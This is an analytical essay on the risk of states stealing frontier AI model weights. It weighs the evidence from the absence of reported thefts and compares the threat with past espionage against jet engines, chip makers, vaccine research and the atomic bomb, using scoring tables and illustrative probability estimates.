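In September 2026 Representative Ro Khanna wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley and is the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their model weights illegally, and for details of how they protect them. Few thefts of weights are publicly known, according to Alper's Reuters story, which the French site Boursorama published in translation as *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées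 dans l'IA*. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters.

At about the same time, Khanna wrote to DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot to ask how they would keep control of very advanced AI, but he did not ask about stolen weights. According to IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks*, the three companies had not answered an earlier request from him by its 22 September deadline.

The request to the American companies was a good one because it covered failed attempts as well as thefts. Full answers would give outsiders their first real evidence of how intensely the companies are targeted. The counts would be hard to compare, since a company that counts every scan of its network could report millions of attempts, while one that counts only serious operations could report three. The data would also omit any attacks the companies had not detected.

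### What the silence is worth

No state is known to have stolen the weights of a leading AI model, but a competent thief might leave no trace. As a calculation with invented numbers shows, the lack of a known theft is therefore little evidence either that AI developers are safe or that China already has the weights.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that some state has stolen a frontier model's weights. If it has, the developer had a 50% chance of noticing, and a theft that it noticed had a 40% chance of becoming public by now. The public would then hear about a theft only 20% of the time (0.5 × 0.4), and there would be silence the other 80%. If no theft has happened, silence is practically certain. After hearing nothing, the analyst should put the chance of a theft at:

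(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.17

The lack of reported thefts has lowered the estimate from 20% to 17%. If thefts had a 90% chance of coming to light, the estimate would have fallen to about 2%. Taking reassurance from the lack of reports therefore depends on developers being good at noticing thefts and honest about them, and the evidence for both is mixed.

The calculation also shows that silence cannot raise the estimated probability of a secret theft, because silence is at least as likely without a theft as with one. Anyone confident that China has the weights needs another reason, such as evidence that the developers guard them poorly.

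The distillation campaigns suggest that the Chinese companies, at least, did not have the weights of the models they were distilling. A company with a copy of Claude's weights could run the model on its own computers and generate as much training data as it liked, without paying resellers or writing software to evade Anthropic's blocks. Yet Z.AI was still extracting answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in mid-2026. A Chinese intelligence service might still have a copy of the weights and keep it to itself, since sharing it with six competing companies could easily reveal that it had one.

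## Which other targets of state theft resemble AI developers more closely?

The record of attacks on AI developers is short and much of it is secret, so forecasters will continue to rely on comparisons with other industries. Besides vaccine research, they can consider aircraft engine designs, chip-making technology and the atomic bomb, all of which states have spent years trying to get.

### Aircraft engines

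In December 2009, the state-owned Chinese planemaker Comac chose the LEAP-1C engine to power its new C919 airliner. GE Aerospace, which makes the engine with the French company Safran, dates the engine's official launch to that decision. A few weeks later, according to American prosecutors, hackers working for China's Ministry of State Security broke into Capstone Turbine, a gas turbine maker in Los Angeles, to steal data and use the company's website to infect visitors' computers.

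That break-in, on or before 8 January 2010, is the earliest in an indictment that prosecutors announced in October 2018. According to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese Intelligence Officers and Their Recruited Hackers and Insiders Conspired to Steal*, officers of the ministry's Jiangsu branch and their hackers spent more than five years trying to steal the technology for an airliner engine that a French and an American company were developing together. The description fits the LEAP. A Chinese state-owned company was working on a comparable engine at the time. The hackers also broke into companies in Arizona, Massachusetts and Oregon that made parts for the engine, and they were still trying in May 2015, when the Oregon company found and removed their malware.

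The officers allegedly had help inside the French company's office in Suzhou. On 25 January 2014 an employee, Tian Xi, infected one of its computers with malware from an intelligence officer. A month later foreign police alerted the company. Gu Gen, who ran IT and security at the office, tipped off the conspirators. The same day, they arranged the deletion of a web domain that could have led investigators to them.

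China's foreign ministry called these accusations fabricated, but a jury has heard evidence about some of them in the case of Xu Yanjun, another Jiangsu officer, who has no known connection with Xu Zewei from the vaccine case. The jury convicted him in November 2021 of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and steal trade secrets, and he was later sentenced to 20 years in prison. According to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison for Espionage*, the evidence at trial covered his role in planting the malware at the French company.

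In *United States v. Xu*, the appeal judgment that upheld the conviction, Davis (2024) explains that the jurors had to agree that a conspiracy existed but not on which acts belonged to it. The verdict is therefore strong evidence of a five-year effort to steal aviation secrets, but weaker evidence of any single break-in.

Xu relied mainly on human sources. Between 2013 and 2018 he and his colleagues invited specialists from companies such as Honeywell, Boeing and Safran to give paid talks in China, usually choosing people who already had ties to the country. Chinese aviation engineers met him before each visit to learn what technology he wanted. Afterwards they assessed what the visitor had revealed and decided what to ask next. While the visitors were at dinner, intelligence officers hacked or copied the computers in their hotel rooms.

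David Zheng, an engineer at GE Aviation, was one guest, visiting in 2017. Before he left home, he copied five export-controlled training documents to his own computer without permission, and after his talk he accepted $3,500. The FBI found out, and Zheng agreed to cooperate. Xu then asked for a list of the files on Zheng's work computer and travelled to Belgium to meet him, carrying $7,000 and blank memory cards. Belgian police arrested Xu there. Xu's later actions show what he wanted, but because the FBI controlled Zheng's side of the exchange, we can't tell what Xu would otherwise have got.

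Xu served only part of his sentence because President Biden granted him clemency in November 2024 as part of a prisoner swap (Rumpf-Whitten and Heinrich, 2024, *US swaps prisoners with China, releasing 3 convicted spies*). In a separate case, a jury convicted another GE engineer in 2022 of conspiring to steal the company's secrets for China's benefit (US Department of Justice, *Former GE Power Engineer Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Economic Espionage*).

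Whatever the spies took, China still doesn't have a certified engine of its own for the C919. 于 (2026), in *C919距离用上国产发动机，又近了一步*, reported on 1 December that the Chinese CJ-1000A was awaiting certification, which people in the industry hoped for in 2027 or 2028. The C919 still flies on the imported LEAP-1C. According to Báo Mới's *Máy bay C919 Trung Quốc thoát cảnh ngừng bàn giao*, Comac needs American permission for each engine it imports, and a source familiar with its plans expected it to deliver about 15 aircraft in 2026 instead of the 28 first planned. Analysts told Kok (2026), in *Why China is racing to develop its own commercial jet engine*, that the hardest part is making the materials. Turbine blades have to survive 1,600°C for thousands of hours, and China struggles to produce the necessary alloys consistently.

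### Chip makers

Between March and June 2025, three Chinese state-sponsored groups sent deceptive emails to companies in Taiwan's chip industry, according to Proofpoint's *Phish and Chips*. They targeted firms that design, make and test chips, and firms that supply the industry with equipment and services. They also targeted investment analysts who specialise in the industry, who may know which factory is behind schedule even though they have no chip designs to steal.

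PC Gamer quotes Proofpoint as saying it had previously seen only sporadic attempts on the semiconductor industry. A security company sees only what reaches its own customers, so part of the rise may reflect who Proofpoint's customers were. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state-sponsored cyberattacks target Taiwan semiconductor industry* mentions a fourth group and reports that some of the operations were still going on. Proofpoint thought espionage was the most likely motive and linked the campaigns to China's strategic priorities, which had included chips for at least a decade.

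In July 2025 a court in Rotterdam sentenced a 43-year-old Russian engineer to three years in prison for giving a person in Russia information from two companies, one of them ASML, which makes the machines that print patterns on chips. He admitted copying files and sending them through the messaging app Signal, according to Euronews' *Dutch court convicts man for sharing sensitive knowledge from tech giant ASML* (2025). The files described how to set up a chip production line. He had worked in the industry from 2015 to 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-ASML Staffer Gets 3 Years in Jail for Stealing Trade Secrets* (2025). For more than four of those years he accessed his employer's internal network without permission, according to Bulin's *A man who shared technological information with Russians was convicted*.

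It is less clear whom the defendant was helping. *Dutch Court Sentences Russian to 3 Years for Sharing Microchip Technology* (The Moscow Times, 2025) reports that the technology went to Russian intelligence, as prosecutors claimed. According to Euronews, the court's findings mention only a person in Russia, and the court acquitted the defendant of taking payment.

Euronews also reports that in 2020 the Dutch intelligence service exposed two Russian spies targeting the country's science and technology sector, one of whom wanted information on AI, chips and nanotechnology. No frontier AI developer was involved, so the case doesn't make Russia a known attacker of those companies. But it shows that a Russian spy was looking for AI research in the same year that Russian hackers were looking for vaccine research.

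### The atomic bomb

Soviet spying on the atomic bomb began in an emergency, after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. Later that year Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist working on Britain's secret atomic research, offered what he knew to Soviet intelligence. He moved to the United States with a British team in 1943 and to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, in 1944. In June 1945 he gave a courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

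After the war ended in the summer of 1945, Fuchs went back to Britain, took a senior post in atomic research and kept passing on secrets until 1949. He confessed in January 1950.

Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, approached the Soviets independently in 1944 because he thought an American monopoly on the bomb would be dangerous. Moscow then had two sources who did not know about each other, so it could check one against the other. The FBI identified Hall from decrypted Soviet telegrams and questioned him in 1951, but prosecutors never charged him because a trial would have exposed the codebreaking. His role became widely known only after the US National Security Agency began publishing the telegrams in 1995.

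The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, which closely followed the American design, on 29 August 1949. Historians commonly estimate that the spies saved the project a year or two. For most of the four years after June 1945, Soviet scientists had the stolen design but lacked the plutonium to use it. To produce it, they had to find uranium, build reactors and learn to run them.

### Scoring the four cases

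Each target in the table scores 2 points where it closely resembles a frontier AI developer, 1 where it partly does and 0 where it differs.

| Feature | Frontier AI developers, late 2026 | Vaccines | Engines | Chips | Atomic bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting demand | Years, with no obvious end | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Shelf life | Months for weights, but a new model soon follows | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
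| Number of holders | About five | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Protection | Fairly good against criminals, doubtful against states | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total out of 8 | | 3 | 6 | 7 | 3 |

Vaccines score 0 on lasting demand because a government with enough doses had little reason to keep stealing. China wanted an engine for the C919 in 2009 and still wants one. It has prioritized chips for as long as it has had an industrial plan to reduce its dependence on foreign chips. The Soviet Union needed an atomic bomb after 1945 to match the United States, and it still needed a better one after testing its first in 1949.

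The alternatives score lowest on shelf life. Vaccine trial results lost their value about as fast as model weights do, but no later set was equally worth stealing, so vaccines score 1. Chip makers introduce a new manufacturing process every two or three years, which gives thieves a reason to return, as new AI models do. But old processes stay useful for decades, so chips also score 1. Engines and the atomic bomb score 0, because an airliner engine sells for decades and the bomb the Soviet Union exploded in 1949 used a four-year-old design.

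Vaccines get 1 for the number of holders, because perhaps 5 to 44 projects were worth spying on. Kok counts three makers of commercial jet engines, GE Aerospace, Pratt & Whitney and Rolls-Royce, and one could add Safran, GE's partner. Only TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung and Intel make the most advanced chips, and they all depend on ASML. Jet engines and chips get 2 because those numbers are close to the five AI developers. The bomb gets 1 because a single project held it. Soviet spies could target several sites, but they couldn't pick the most careless of five competitors.

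The scores for protection are the least certain, because nobody has publicly placed these industries on RAND's scale. Engine and chip makers get 2 because, roughly like AI developers, they are rich companies with professional security teams and thousands of employees who need sensitive documents to do their jobs. Vaccine research gets 1 because some of it was done in such companies and some in small firms and universities. The bomb gets 0 because the US Army put Los Alamos behind fences and guards and censored its residents' mail, which no AI developer does.

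Adding up the columns gives all four features equal weight, but demand matters most, because a government won't steal a secret it doesn't want, however badly the owner guards it. If demand counts double, the bomb moves ahead of vaccines by 5 points to 3. Chips score at least as high as vaccines on every feature, so they stay ahead under any weighting. Vaccines could overtake engines only if shelf life counted more than four times as much as each of the other features.

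### What each case would lead one to expect

A security team that learned from the engine case would prepare for a campaign lasting at least five years, about five times as long as the well-documented vaccine wave. It would worry about a researcher who accepts a paid invitation to speak abroad and leaves a laptop in the hotel. It would check who runs IT in its foreign offices. It would also help its suppliers look for intruders, because the hackers in the engine case were still inside one supplier's network a year after the French company discovered them.

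The known AI cases partly fit this pattern, since they include insiders and attacks through suppliers, but none has been proven to involve recruitment. Linwei Ding seems to have acted on his own initiative, whereas Xu spent years cultivating people who might never have thought of stealing.

The chip industry's experience suggests that states may also target the investors and analysts who follow AI companies and the firms that equip their data centres. It also suggests that a state's long-running interest can produce sudden bursts of attempts. A team that saw attempts triple in one spring might mistake this for a passing crisis. The Dutch case suggests that a country under sanctions may value ordinary technology that works, though in AI, open-weight models already meet much of that demand.

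The atomic bomb project suggests that some employees would volunteer secrets to a foreign state. Neither Fuchs nor Hall spied for money, so checks on their debts and spending would not have found them. An AI researcher who thinks that no single company or country should control the most powerful models might reason as Hall did. The project is also the best warning against assuming that spying will end when an emergency does, because the theft began during the war and continued afterward because of the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union.

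### Factories, and free alternatives

A state that steals the designs for an engine, a chip or a bomb still has to build it. The Soviet Union took four years to build an atomic bomb from stolen designs, and China has been trying to build its own airliner engine for well over a decade. Model weights are the finished product, so a state that copied them could run them within days if it already owned enough computers.

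Predictions based on any of the three alternatives would therefore underestimate how quickly a state would benefit from stealing weights, and perhaps how hard it would try. The alternatives are better guides to the theft of algorithmic secrets, because those are also instructions that a thief needs equipment and skilled people to follow.

The engine and chip cases also mislead in the other direction, because they probably overstate a government's motive to steal model weights. In those markets, a government could only buy from a foreign supplier that might refuse, spend decades catching up, or steal. Nobody gives away a jet engine that is six months behind the best one, which is why Comac has airframes standing outside its factory without engines. A government that wants AI has a fourth choice, because it can use open-weight models.

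The best-documented commercial cases also involve theft by China. This is partly because of what China did and partly because of where people looked. In November 2018, days after announcing the engine indictment, American prosecutors started a programme devoted to Chinese economic espionage. The engine and Taiwanese cases are weak evidence about Iran, which is not building an airliner engine, and about North Korea, whose hackers mostly want money.

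### Does a mixture do better?

One advantage of combining the cases is that their circumstances differ. One began with a pandemic, another with a world war and a third with an order for airliners, so a pattern found in all of them is less likely to be a product of any one set of circumstances. One such pattern is going through a partner. Lazarus reached a vaccine maker through a software supplier, the Jiangsu hackers attacked parts makers, the groups in Taiwan approached equipment suppliers, and Fuchs entered Los Alamos with a British team that the Americans had accepted largely on Britain's word.

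The choice of cases matters more for predicting insider theft. No known vaccine theft depended on an employee, while the other three cases all involved at least one. Applying the earlier calculation about emergencies to the vaccine case alone puts the middle 90% of the probability for insider theft between 3% and 78%. Using all four cases moves that range to between 34% and 92%. If the Dutch engineer doesn't count, because he may not have been working for a state, the range is 19% to 81%. Including the other cases corrects the misleading impression that insider theft is unlikely, but the estimate is still far from precise.

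The mixture is also a biased sample, and adding more cases of the same kind won't fix that. People remember these four cases because states tried to steal something. A fair sample would include valuable technologies that states left alone, which produce no indictments. The mixture can therefore help predict how a state will steal once it has decided to, but not how likely it is to make that decision. It is also a poor guide to the chance of success, since the cases that reach court are often the ones that went wrong.

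A sensible weight for each case would depend on how closely it resembles AI on the point in question and on how good the evidence is. Chips have the highest score in the table, but the evidence here consists of a few months of emails and one employee. A trial and an appeal tested the evidence on engines, so engines could reasonably count for more. Take the question of whether a Chinese campaign against AI developers would last more than five years, with invented figures throughout:

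| Case | Weight | Chance of more than five years, judging from this case alone | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 40% | 90% | 36% |
| Chips | 30% | 80% | 24% |
| Atomic bomb | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Vaccines | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Mixture | 100% | | 80% |

Weighting the cases equally would give a forecast of 70%, and using the vaccine case alone would give 20%. Including the other cases changes the forecast far more than small adjustments to their weighting.

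The weights should change with the country. For Russia, the atomic bomb and the Dutch cases should get more weight than the engine cases, although the Soviet Union of the 1940s only loosely resembles today's Russian state. For Iran, the Mabna Institute's five years of copying from universities is better evidence than anything in the table. For North Korea, the vaccine case might keep as much as half the weight, because it is one of the few in which the country's hackers went after research. The rest should go to its remote-worker schemes.
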